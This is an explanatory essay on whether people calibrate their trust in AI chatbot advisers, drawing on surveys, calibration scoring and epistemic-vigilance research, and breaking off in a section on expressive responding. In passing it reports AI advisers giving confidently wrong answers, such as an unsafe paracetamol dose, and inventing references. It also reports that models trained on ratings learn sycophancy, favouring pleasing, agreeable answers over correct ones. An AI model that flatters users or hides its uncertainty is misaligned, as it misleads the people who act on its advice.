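# Will people calibrate their trust in AI advisers, or use them to hear what they like?

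## What would it mean to calibrate trust in an AI adviser?

An AI adviser is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that a person consults for information, a judgement or a recommendation. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These systems answer questions about medicine, money, politics and marriage in much the same fluent tone whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers call the healthy response to such a source calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the source is on the question being asked. It is still unclear whether people trust AI advisers in this way or mostly use them to hear what they like.

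Suppose a man with a bad back asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) he can safely take in a day. The chatbot says six grams and gives a neat explanation. The usual limit for a healthy adult is four grams, and exceeding it can destroy the liver. He then asks who pays the new tariff on imported steel, and the chatbot answers just as smoothly that the exporting country's government does. The importing company actually pays it at the border and often passes some of the cost on to its customers. The best chatbots of 2026 would probably get both questions right, but they still get harder ones wrong, and they sound the same when they do.

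### Choosing, believing, relying, repeating

Studies of trust in AI often fail to distinguish four things the man might do. He may choose the chatbot as his source, as he already has by picking it over the leaflet in the box. He may believe its answer. He may rely on the answer, which means acting on it or adopting it, whether or not he says he trusts the source. In this case, that would mean taking the tablets. Finally, he may repeat the answer to someone else. He can do little with the answer about steel except repeat it, perhaps to his brother-in-law, or vote on trade policy.

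Any of these can happen without the others. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported on an April 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called chatbots very convenient. So people choose an adviser they only partly believe. Sometimes they do not choose it at all. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, usually while looking for something else.

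People can also rely on an AI system they distrust because they have nothing better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. People may repeat an answer to win an argument. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, about 8% reported using chatbots to gather information for this purpose. That is a small share, but for them an answer's usefulness does not depend much on whether it is true.

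Choice, belief and reliance are worth distinguishing because different kinds of evidence measure them. Company logs record what people choose, surveys record what they say they believe, and experiments mostly record how far they rely on advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own chat logs, acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

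### The arithmetic of calibrated trust

The idea of calibrated trust came to the study of AI advisers from research on automated systems in workplaces and industry. John Lee and Katrina See defined calibration in 2004 as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, adopts their wording. Lee and See also described functional specificity, meaning trust that follows the strengths of particular functions and not just the system as a whole. A chatbot doesn't display separate functions the way a cockpit does, but it can be much better at one subject than another.

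Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time about medicines and 50% of the time about tariffs, and a user asks it 100 questions on each. It gets 140 of the 200 right, or 70%, and makes 10 mistakes about medicines and 50 about tariffs. Suppose also that looking up an answer always shows whether it is wrong, and that the user has time to look up 100 answers.

Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 questions about medicines, 90% of them correctly, and 100 about tariffs, 50% of them correctly, and a user has time to check 100 answers. A calibrated user trusts the medicines answers at 90% and the tariff answers at 50%, so he checks only the tariff answers. He catches 50 mistakes and misses 10. An uncalibrated user who trusts every answer at 70% has no reason to favour one subject, so he splits his checks evenly. He catches about 5 mistakes on medicines and 25 on tariffs, and misses 30. Both users make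 the same number of checks, and both trust the adviser at 70% on average, which matches its overall accuracy.

| User | Trust: medicines | Trust: tariffs | What the user does | Mistakes accepted | Right answers thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated by subject | 90% | 50% | Checks every tariff answer | 10 | 0 |
| Same trust everywhere | 70% | 70% | Checks half of each | 30 | 0 |
| Impressed by the medicines answers | 90% | 90% | Checks nothing | 60 | 0 |
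| Burned once | Near 0% | Near 0% | Ignores everything | 0 | 140 |

*From Process to Evidence* proposes two rates for measuring reliance: how often a user accepts a correct answer, and how often a user catches an incorrect one. Both are needed because a user can avoid every mistake and still gain nothing from the adviser, as in the last row of the table.

The table treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but mistakes differ in how much harm they do. A check is worth making when the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do, exceeds the effort of checking. The harm has to be more than ten times the effort of a check if the adviser is 90% reliable, and more than twice if it is 50% reliable. A paracetamol overdose is far worse than the trouble of phoning a pharmacist, so a calibrated user makes the call, even though he trusts the adviser more about medicines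 than about tariffs. He may well leave the steel answer unchecked, which is sensible because none of his decisions depend on it. Anyone who inferred his trust from his checking would wrongly conclude that he trusted the adviser more about tariffs.

### Right on average, and still unable to tell

Researchers on probability judgement consider a person calibrated if the things they call 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains. By this definition, a user who puts 70% trust in everything an AI says is perfectly calibrated if 70% of it is true. Someone who answers 50% to every question is also perfectly calibrated when half the cases are positive, though their answers give no information about any particular case.

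Researchers therefore score a further quality called resolution, which is how well a person sorts cases into more and less likely ones. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. It breaks down as

$$B = \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}) + \sum_i s_i (c_i - a_i)^2 - \sum_i s_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2$$

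where $c_i$ is a level of confidence the person uses, $s_i$ the share of answers that get that level, $a_i$ the share of those that are in fact right, and $\bar{a}$ the share right overall. The sum that is added is calibration error, and the sum that is subtracted is resolution. The opening term depends only on how often the adviser is right. The 70%-everywhere user has no calibration error and no resolution, and scores 0.21. The user who is calibrated by subject has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.17. Someone who could spot every wrong answer would score 0.

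In this example, knowing which subjects the adviser is good and bad at removes only about a fifth of the error. The rest is error within each subject. A calibrated user knows that half the tariff answers are wrong but can't tell which ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do at that harder task. They showed 122 people answers from three language models, each with the explanation the model gave by default. Each person judged how likely each of 40 answers was to be correct. The study measured the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly picked right answer than in a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities, which users never see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations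 did not convey this information to readers. In a follow-up, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Those models are long out of date, and the questions were hard enough that the models got only 50% to 63% right. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but that does not make the remaining ones easier to notice, because they probably fall on harder questions, where a layperson has less basis for judging the answer.

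People's calibration can also improve while their ability to tell cases apart barely changes. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's probabilities in a cautious form, with fewer near-certain predictions. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' hardly changed. Accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points in all three groups, with no sign of a difference between them, so the cautious display mainly made people less sure of themselves. The novices were rating their own judgements, not an adviser's, but a warning that makes users more doubtful of every answer can probably bring average trust to the right level in the same way, without making users better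 at picking out the bad answers.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn an AI's limitations, makes a similar distinction. Effective help depends on users recognising when a system is reliable and when it is not, which a shift in their average trust does not achieve. Surveys suggest that many people already doubt AI in general. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. But in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, only 20% said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. The 57% figure also does not measure how many errors people missed.

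### How many people ask, and about what

The best general figures on chatbot use come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half (49%) use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, though the question changed slightly in between. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among people who do not use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, so the users in any study of AI advice are a self-selected and more trusting group.

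The share of people who use AI for health depends a lot on the question asked. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, offered respondents eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, and 34% of adults picked at least one. A quarter use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% turn to AI for health information and advice, including 16% who had asked about mental health in the past year. About a third is a fair summary, though it seems some of those people would not call what they are doing seeking "medical advice".

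People use chatbots less for news and politics. Haner reports that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and another 20% do so rarely. Just 1% prefer to get their news that way. About 56% of Verasight's respondents never use chatbots to learn about politics. But 24% use them to fact-check something they saw or heard, and 37% would be at least somewhat comfortable letting one help them choose a candidate.

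Anthropic's researchers took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and classed 6% of them as requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Some users asked high-stakes questions, including about medication dosage, and some said they had asked an AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. Claude's users are not typical of the public. The 6% also leaves out questions that only seek facts or general opinions, such as the man's question about steel, so advice in the broader sense must be much more common. OpenAI's data also suggest this. ChatGPT's leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, and outside work, people mostly ask it for information or clarification.

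Advice about careers and relationships is hard to fit into the idea of calibration. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that matching trust to reliability presupposes that somebody can say whether the advice was correct. There is a right answer about what dose is safe or who hands over the money at the border, but mostly not about whether to leave a job. An adviser may also change what the person wants, which changes the standard for judging the advice. Some researchers would propose a better formal model, with known values for each outcome, but Benk and Sokol answer that such a model works only once the decision is already settled.

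Calibration does not apply to the final choice of whether to leave a job, but it probably does apply to the advice leading up to it. That advice usually rests on claims about notice periods, savings or the local market, and trust in those claims can be well or badly calibrated.

### Two expectations

The theory of epistemic vigilance holds that people have evolved abilities for judging whether to believe what others tell them. If this is right, an AI adviser that gives bad answers should lose influence, and lose it soonest on the subjects where its answers are worst. Users would gradually move towards the top row of the table, trusting the adviser on medicines and checking its answers on tariffs.

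Research on expressive sharing, in which people pass on news more for what it shows about them or how it feels than for its truth, suggests that people will choose and repeat AI advice that fits what they already believe, want or identify with. The man would then care more about which side of the family argument the answer on steel helps than about whether it is correct.

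## How do people decide whom to believe, and does that work on a machine?

The expectation that a bad adviser will lose influence comes from an argument about how human communication could have lasted. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) note that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to influence what listeners think or do, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. If speakers deceived listeners too often, listening would do people more harm than good, and they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans instead rely on one another's word for almost everything. Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can sort good information from bad well enough to benefit on average, and that this ability probably evolved alongside communication.

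According to this argument, people who have a reason to hide the truth are a greater danger than people who are mistaken. On average, other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so someone who trusted everybody's competence blindly would do quite well. An AI adviser's failures, however, are usually mistakes. The chatbot that recommended six grams of paracetamol, for example, had nothing to gain from it.

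Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the 2010 paper, developed the argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he traces it to work on animal signals by the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs are hunting them. A sick or lame gazelle can't do this, so the jump is a reliable sign that the animal would outrun the dogs. Mercier thinks our ancestors began closer to chimpanzees, which usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. He rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and slowly grew more suspicious in an arms race. Humans came to accept far more from each other, and could do so safely because they checked what they were told. He calls the abilities involved "open vigilance" to stress that they let people accept more.

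Mercier also holds that people err more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. His examples are people who distrust vaccines or believe that a US election was stolen, all of whom have heard the correct version somewhere and rejected it. These examples are weak evidence, because each of these people has also accepted something false, so their cases could count as either kind of error. His better evidence is the long record of propaganda and advertising campaigns that changed few minds. If he is right, the typical user of an AI adviser loses more by ignoring good answers than by believing bad ones, like the user who saw one mistake and then rejected 140 correct answers.

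### Checking the speaker and checking the message

A listener can judge a source by whether it knows the subject and whether it means well. Sperber and colleagues note that both depend on the topic and the circumstances. You might trust a friend on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Tracking these differences takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people rated strangers' faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with those of people who could look for as long as they liked. The correlation for competence was lower, at 0.52. These correlations don't show whether the ratings were accurate.

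People can do better than first impressions, and they start young. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before. By age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

Listeners also compare the message with what they already believe. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up related beliefs, and Sperber and colleagues argue that using them as a rough test of the sentence takes almost no extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Hardly anyone qualifies that young, so you must either doubt Lucy or give up the idea that Gil is a doctor. Your choice depends on how much you trust Lucy and how firmly you believed that Gil was a doctor. The test takes little effort because it covers only the few beliefs that the sentence brought to mind, so it misses many conflicts with your other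 beliefs.

When listeners won't take a claim on trust, the speaker can offer reasons, and the listeners can judge whether the conclusion follows from them, whatever they think of the speaker. Mercier and Sperber believe that human reasoning evolved mainly for this exchange, which would explain why people are so much better at finding arguments for their own side than against it. Two people who disagree but both want the right answer can divide the work, each arguing for one view and looking for flaws in the other. Someone who reasons alone, or among friends who agree, has nobody to find the flaws and tends to become overconfident. In laboratory studies, Mercier says, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite easily once they see a good argument for the right one.

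Sperber and colleagues based this account on work from several fields, and they call some of their assumptions rather speculative. Experiments support the claim that adults and children check what they hear, but the claim that natural selection shaped the checks for that purpose rests mostly on reasoning about what communication needs in order to last.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

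Confidence is a useful test of the theory because speakers can easily fake it. If listeners believed whoever sounded surest, bluffing would always work.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. As The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes the set-up, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People assume at first that a confident source is probably right, and they drop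 the assumption when they see that the source's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used an informant's confidence and accuracy just as adults did, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues propose that a confident speaker is in effect making a pledge, and will lose reputation if the message proves false, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In three of their four experiments, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one hesitant, and were more likely to follow the confident one. After the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the hesitant person more. In the third and fourth experiments, some participants chose between a more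 and a less confident adviser, and others between a more and a less competent one. They followed the more confident or more competent adviser, who proved wrong in both cases, but the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one. So listeners were punishing more than error, and seem to have treated confidence as a promise that the speaker had broken.

Listeners also care whether a speaker had good grounds for being confident. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) compares two hypothetical witnesses. One confidently names the wrong passenger because the man has an identical twin, and the other names the right passenger by luck, having seen only the back of his head. Two experiments supported the predictions that a confident speaker who is wrong regains trust if the evidence was strong, and that a confident speaker who is right loses trust if the evidence was weak.

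In all these studies the experimenters told participants whether the speaker was right. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examined what happens when nobody tells them. In its first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen full-length pictures suggested a ten-pound range for each stranger, claiming about 95% confidence to some participants and about 30% to others. For the first five photographs the adviser was either right every time or off by two to four ranges every time, and participants learned the true weight after each guess. Confidence helped the accurate adviser, but participants rated the confident, inaccurate one low on credibility, as Tenney's results would suggest.

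In a second study, Sah and colleagues made the feedback unavailable or made participants pay for it. Confident advisers then influenced participants whether or not their advice was accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident. This result matters most for AI advisers, because people punish misplaced confidence when they discover it, but confidence makes them less likely to check.

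### Are listeners any good at catching lies?

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that listeners check much of what they hear. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read sentences about invented Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and were then told whether each one was true or false. When participants were distracted as they learned the answer, they later tended to remember false sentences as true, as though belief came first and doubt needed extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to care whether a Monishna is a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues compare listening to walking down a crowded street, where people are relaxed but keep half an eye on everyone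 else and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

On this account, people check claims that are relevant to them and accept the rest unchecked. The answer about who pays the steel tariff affects none of the man's own decisions, so he would probably accept it.

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian grants that listeners watch for deception, which he calls bare vigilance. He distinguishes this from effective vigilance, which would mean that they often catch it. Research on lie detection suggests that they don't, because lying leaves only a few weak signs. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that even trained people have trouble telling when someone is lying, even when the liar is three years old. Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest most of the time. Listeners contribute a little by occasionally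 thinking hard about a doubtful claim, which works well but takes too much effort to do often.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies that speakers tell the truth largely because they expect listeners to check. A ticket inspector who catches hardly anyone may still be the reason most passengers pay. This seems a good answer as far as it goes, because lie-detection studies mostly test whether people can spot a lie immediately from a face or voice, while many liars get caught later, when the facts come out and their reputation suffers. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test, since both sides expect to find honest speakers.

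Michaelian's and Sperber's positions are hard to apply to AI advisers because both depend on speakers being people. Michaelian relies on speakers' honesty, and Sperber on their fear of being found out. Michaelian largely sets aside simple error, arguing that people are generally competent because false beliefs tend to harm whoever holds them. A language model isn't harmed by being wrong about paracetamol, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

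### What the checks have to work with when the speaker is a machine

According to the theory, listeners pay most attention to a source's motives, and a chatbot shows none. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) hypothesizes that people therefore tend to believe chatbots by default. Chatbots really are fluent, patient and helpful, and they have no personal stake in most answers. In a person, these qualities would be evidence of reliability, because speaking fluently about a difficult subject usually takes knowledge, and patiently helping a stranger takes time that the helper could have spent on something else. A language model produces the same qualities easily, whether its answer is right or wrong. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would carry in a person. Listeners look for reasons to doubt a source, and when they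 find none they tend to accept what it says.

Maynard explains why people wouldn't discount all this as they do advertising. An advertisement has an obvious motive, and everyone sees the same advertisement. A chatbot answers the user's question for their own circumstances, which looks sincere because it would take a person effort. The company that runs the chatbot has interests too, but users would have to think beyond the conversation to consider them.

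Competence is also hard to judge. People learn whom to trust on a subject partly by seeing who has been right before and partly from others who know the person. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, points out that a human claim can usually be traced to someone with a record, a reputation and something to gain or lose. A chatbot's answer draws on more sources than the chatbot could name, and in a plain chat it has no author to look up. Citations let readers trace some of the sources, but an invented reference looks just like a real one.

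A user's own experience is a weak guide to a chatbot's reliability, because serious errors are uncommon and hard to recognise. Kubsch cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues (2026) in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. If the errors fall independently, someone who asks ten such questions has roughly a 25% to 60% chance of getting no unsafe answer. Other users who might warn him are in the same position. Sperber and colleagues argued, long before chatbots, that a reputation adds little evidence when it spreads among people who can't check it, however many of them repeat it. They also thought it reasonable for people to use Google without knowing how it ranks pages, because users had seen it succeed and could still judge the pages it led them to. When a chatbot answers directly, users lose much of that second check.

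The argument of Vullioud and colleagues only partly applies to chatbots. Users can still withdraw their trust from a chatbot that they catch being confidently wrong, as they would from a person, and several experimenters have tested whether they do. But the threat of losing trust doesn't make a chatbot careful, because it loses nothing when its confidence is misplaced. A chatbot that has misinformed one user about tariffs will answer the next one just as confidently. Its developer may lose customers and correct the next version, but only for errors that somebody noticed.

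Listeners do shape chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. By Sperber's reasoning this should encourage honesty, but raters can only mark down the mistakes they notice, so a chatbot trained on inattentive people's ratings will learn to please them. Maynard cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

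The confident tone is partly a design choice. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured carry some information about reliability, but the default wording leaves it out. Maynard gives this choice too little weight when he writes that language models have no native way of marking the limits of their knowledge.

Of the checks people use, weighing arguments is the one an AI adviser might improve. Mercier blames much of people's stubbornness on not being able to answer back to whoever is trying to convince them, and they can answer back to a chatbot. The man can ask why the importer would pay the tariff, object that the news said otherwise, and get a reply. But he may also ask the chatbot whether its argument is any good. Maynard worries about this more than about false answers, because the user then leaves the judging to the chatbot as well as the work. Kubsch adds that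 a second chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to accept or question its verdict, and a person who accepts it unexamined is still relying on an unchecked claim. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a second adviser with different faults will catch some of the first one's errors, though somebody still has to decide when to stop asking.

### The check that still works

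People can compare a claim with their existing beliefs without knowing anything about the speaker, so this check should work on a chatbot's answer as it does on a person's. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, tested this with 99 Polish university students. Each read one of three conversations between a user and an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same style and at similar length. One was accurate. Another included the claims that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third included the claim that electromagnetic fields from the muscles realign the brain's pathways.

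| Conversation | Credibility (1 to 7) | Agreement with the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.30 | 5.64 |
| Moderately false | 3.73 | 4.09 |
| Wildly false | 3.36 | 4.03 |

The students noticed that something was wrong, even though all three conversations were equally fluent. This is evidence against the strong claim that fluent prose stops people from noticing errors. But their ratings of the two false conversations didn't differ reliably, so the study doesn't show that they grew more sceptical as the claims grew more absurd. They still rated the false advice near the middle of the scale, and the three groups didn't differ reliably in how willing they were to pass the conversation on. The study was small, covered one topic, and used errors that a student could plausibly recognise, which are easier to catch than a wrong dose in a sensible-looking answer.

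Kubsch explains how the check fails, using the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The correct answer is that some of the ball's energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. This fits what the student knows, so she can accept it quickly. If the AI tells her that each bounce uses energy up, she can reject that just as quickly, provided she remembers that energy is conserved. Now suppose the AI tells her that gravity drains a little of the ball's energy by doing negative work as it rises. That is wrong, because gravity returns all of that energy on the way down. But the explanation uses correct terminology and doesn't connect with anything she has in mind, so her quick check gives no result. She can work it through, ask somebody who knows, or let the technical language persuade her.

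The same thing happens with medicines and tariffs. Twelve 500-milligram tablets a day will strike the man as too many if he remembers that the box says eight. If he has never read the box, he has nothing to compare the answer with. He may accept the wrong answer on steel even more readily, because "a tariff on a country" sounds like something the country pays. Kubsch observes that checking an answer against a misconception leads people to accept errors that fit it and object to the truth. Someone who uses this check faithfully on political questions will tend to accept whatever agrees with his side.

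### What remains conjecture

Maynard hypothesizes that several psychological effects combine in conversations with AI to switch off people's vigilance. He says nobody has tested this directly. Some of the individual effects have good support, such as the finding that people judge fluent statements to be truer, even after a warning. He also suggests that relying on AI weakens people's habit of judging for themselves. He cites Gerlich (2025), a study of 666 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but acknowledges that people who think less critically may simply use AI more.

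Maynard may also overstate how far AI falls outside what human vigilance evolved or learned to handle. In the second study by Sah and colleagues, participants followed confident, supposedly human advisers who were often wrong. The essential condition was that nobody told the participants about the errors. On that reading, an AI adviser is an extreme case of a familiar problem, the expert whose mistakes the client never sees. Maynard expects people to do better when they get clear feedback about mistakes, know the subject, or compare several sources. He also notes that much human scepticism is learned, and that people became more wary of advertising over the twentieth century. They could likewise become wary of chatbots if wrong answers had some feature they could learn to recognise.

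Kubsch answers Mercier more directly. He accepts that people are hard to fool in ordinary conversation, because fluent and confident speakers put their reputations at risk. But he argues that training a model to give answers people like reproduces that manner without the risk. He concludes that people's ability to judge speakers is intact, but the cues it depends on are no longer reliable. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which readers slowed down at sentences that contradicted what they knew, even when told to ignore the contradiction. He says it is still untested whether some people are consistently more likely than others to act on that signal, especially when an AI is confidently wrong.

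Maynard therefore thinks the alarm often doesn't sound, while Kubsch thinks it sounds and the reader overrides it. Reading times could help distinguish the two accounts. If people who know better read a chatbot's false claim without slowing down, that supports Maynard's account. If they slow down and accept it anyway, that supports Kubsch's. The answer would affect the remedy, because people whose alarm doesn't sound need a warning from outside, while people who override it need a reason, or the habit, to stop and check.

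They also disagree about who is most at risk. Maynard speculates that clever and well-educated users may be more vulnerable, since they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems, and are good at justifying their beliefs. Kubsch expects AI in classrooms to widen the gap between strong and weak students, because strong students have more knowledge to check answers against and more practice doing so. Both could be right about different errors. For example, a programmer may catch every invented function name and still let the AI decide how to frame the problem.

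## Why do people pass on claims they may not believe, and does the same hold for taking advice?

The theory of epistemic vigilance concerns listeners who want to know what is true, but people who pass a story on often want something else from it. In 2016 many Americans repeated the "Pizzagate" rumour, which held that senior Democrats were running a paedophile ring from the back of a Washington pizzeria. One man took a rifle there to free the children. Nearly everyone else who repeated the story carried on with their lives, which is hard to explain if they believed that children were being held there.

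If people treated a chatbot's answers as they treated Pizzagate, the chatbot could be wrong about tariffs for years without losing influence, because they weren't using it for accurate answers. Whether this would happen depends on how many of the people who repeat false claims don't believe them, and on whether their reasons for repeating a claim also apply when they ask for advice.

### Stories that work as badges

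The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Absurd Stories, Ideologies, and Motivated Cognition*, argues that people often imagine stories that defy common sense, such as Pizzagate, without believing them. She defines a belief as an attitude that responds to evidence and guides action, so an attitude that stubbornly does neither is probably not a belief, even if the person sincerely calls it one. She compares these stories to myths and television drama. Viewers know that the politicians in *House of Cards* are invented, but many find the series believable and reason that it could only be believable if real politics were about that corrupt. In the same way, someone who enjoys Pizzagate without taking it literally can come to believe that Democrats are wicked. Proving that the pizzeria has no back room doesn't change that belief. Her argument covers only stories that defy common sense,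 so it doesn't apply to a plausible mistake about who pays a tariff.

One explanation for why people share fake stories is that doing so signals commitment to a group. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, places that idea within costly signalling theory, which also explains why gazelles leap when they see a predator. A signal is convincing when faking it would require too great a sacrifice. Anybody might repeat something true, so doing so is weak evidence of loyalty. But if you repeat something that outsiders find ridiculous, you lose their respect, which shows your own side that you value its opinion more. Wernerfelt (2024), in *The Origin and Function of Arbitrary Signals*, uses a similar idea in an economic model where people break a social norm partly to get into a group that attracts them. His examples include long hair, a brand of cigarettes and denying the result of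 an election.

Galeotti and Liveriero (2026), in *Preposterous Fake News, the Breach of Democratic Trust, and Intellectual Humility*, call their version of this view expressivist. They argue that people share preposterous news for practical reasons, to express their commitment to a certain story about society, and not because they have reasons to think it true. They advise other citizens to drop the superior tone and show some intellectual humility, in the hope of restoring a minimum of trust.

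Social media also makes it easy to disown a claim after sharing it. Marsili points out that nobody has settled whether a repost endorses a post or only passes it along, so people who repost can choose later which one they meant. When an interviewer asked Donald Trump why he had retweeted invented crime statistics from a neo-Nazi account, he replied, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me." People can disown a chatbot's claims in much the same way. The man with the bad back can tell his brother-in-law that, according to ChatGPT, the exporting country pays the steel tariff, and blame the chatbot if that turns out to be wrong.

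Schulz and Scheller (2024), in *Being a Believer*, doubt that most people who make such claims are pretending. These speakers take offence when someone contradicts them on the facts, and faking that commitment across many claims and conversations would take unusual acting talent. Schulz and Scheller still think social identity explains the behaviour, but signalling to others is only one of four ways it could do so. People might also adopt a claim to ease the discomfort of facts that clash with their loyalties, and in that case they would come to believe it.

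### Most people hold back

Sharing outright falsehoods is less common than its notoriety suggests. Marsili cites studies in which a small minority of internet users accounts for most of the misinformation read and shared online.

*Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020) suggests that people avoid sharing fake news because others would trust them less, as Mercier's theory of vigilance would predict. In four preregistered experiments with 3,656 participants, people lost trust in a media outlet or a person that shared a fake story, even when the story suited their own politics. One fake story among real ones reduced trust more than one real story among fake ones increased it. Most participants also said they would have to be paid to share fake news.

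INSEAD Knowledge's *The Social Costs of Not Sharing Fake News* describes people who must choose between spreading misinformation and being excluded from their group. So whether sharing a false story harms the sharer depends a good deal on who sees it, and participants in an experiment probably judge a stranger's post more harshly than the sharer's friends would.

Many people may not think about accuracy when they share. Pennycook and colleagues (2021) asked some Americans whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. Among Republicans, 16% thought a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it. People shared less false news when the researchers got them to think about accuracy. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that people can usually tell true from false and prefer not to spread falsehoods,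 but that social media draws their attention elsewhere.

*Sharing Truths About the Self* (Tran, 2022) suggests that people repost news mainly to present an image of themselves. Learning that a story is false would put them off, but because their attention is on how they look, they often don't consider whether it is. Their followers may then take the story as news, even though it was posted mainly to present that image.

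Reminding people about accuracy could also backfire, according to *Information Sharing with Social Image Concerns and the Spread of Fake News* (Sisak and Denter, 2025). In the paper's mathematical model, people share stories either to show their worldview or to look good at telling real news from fake. Someone who wants to look discerning but can't spot fakes will tend to share surprising stories, because these are the ones worth passing on, and people who invent news can easily make it surprising. A reminder that moves people from showing loyalty to showing off their judgement could therefore make the information they share worse, even if none of them is insincere.

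### Paying people to stop cheering

Expressive responding, a close relative of expressive sharing, means giving a survey answer that signals loyalty but that the respondent does not believe. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a well-known test of it, run just after Trump's first inauguration. His press secretary had claimed that the crowd was the largest ever. The researchers surveyed 1,388 American adults using one photograph of Trump's crowd and one of Barack Obama's, which was plainly bigger.

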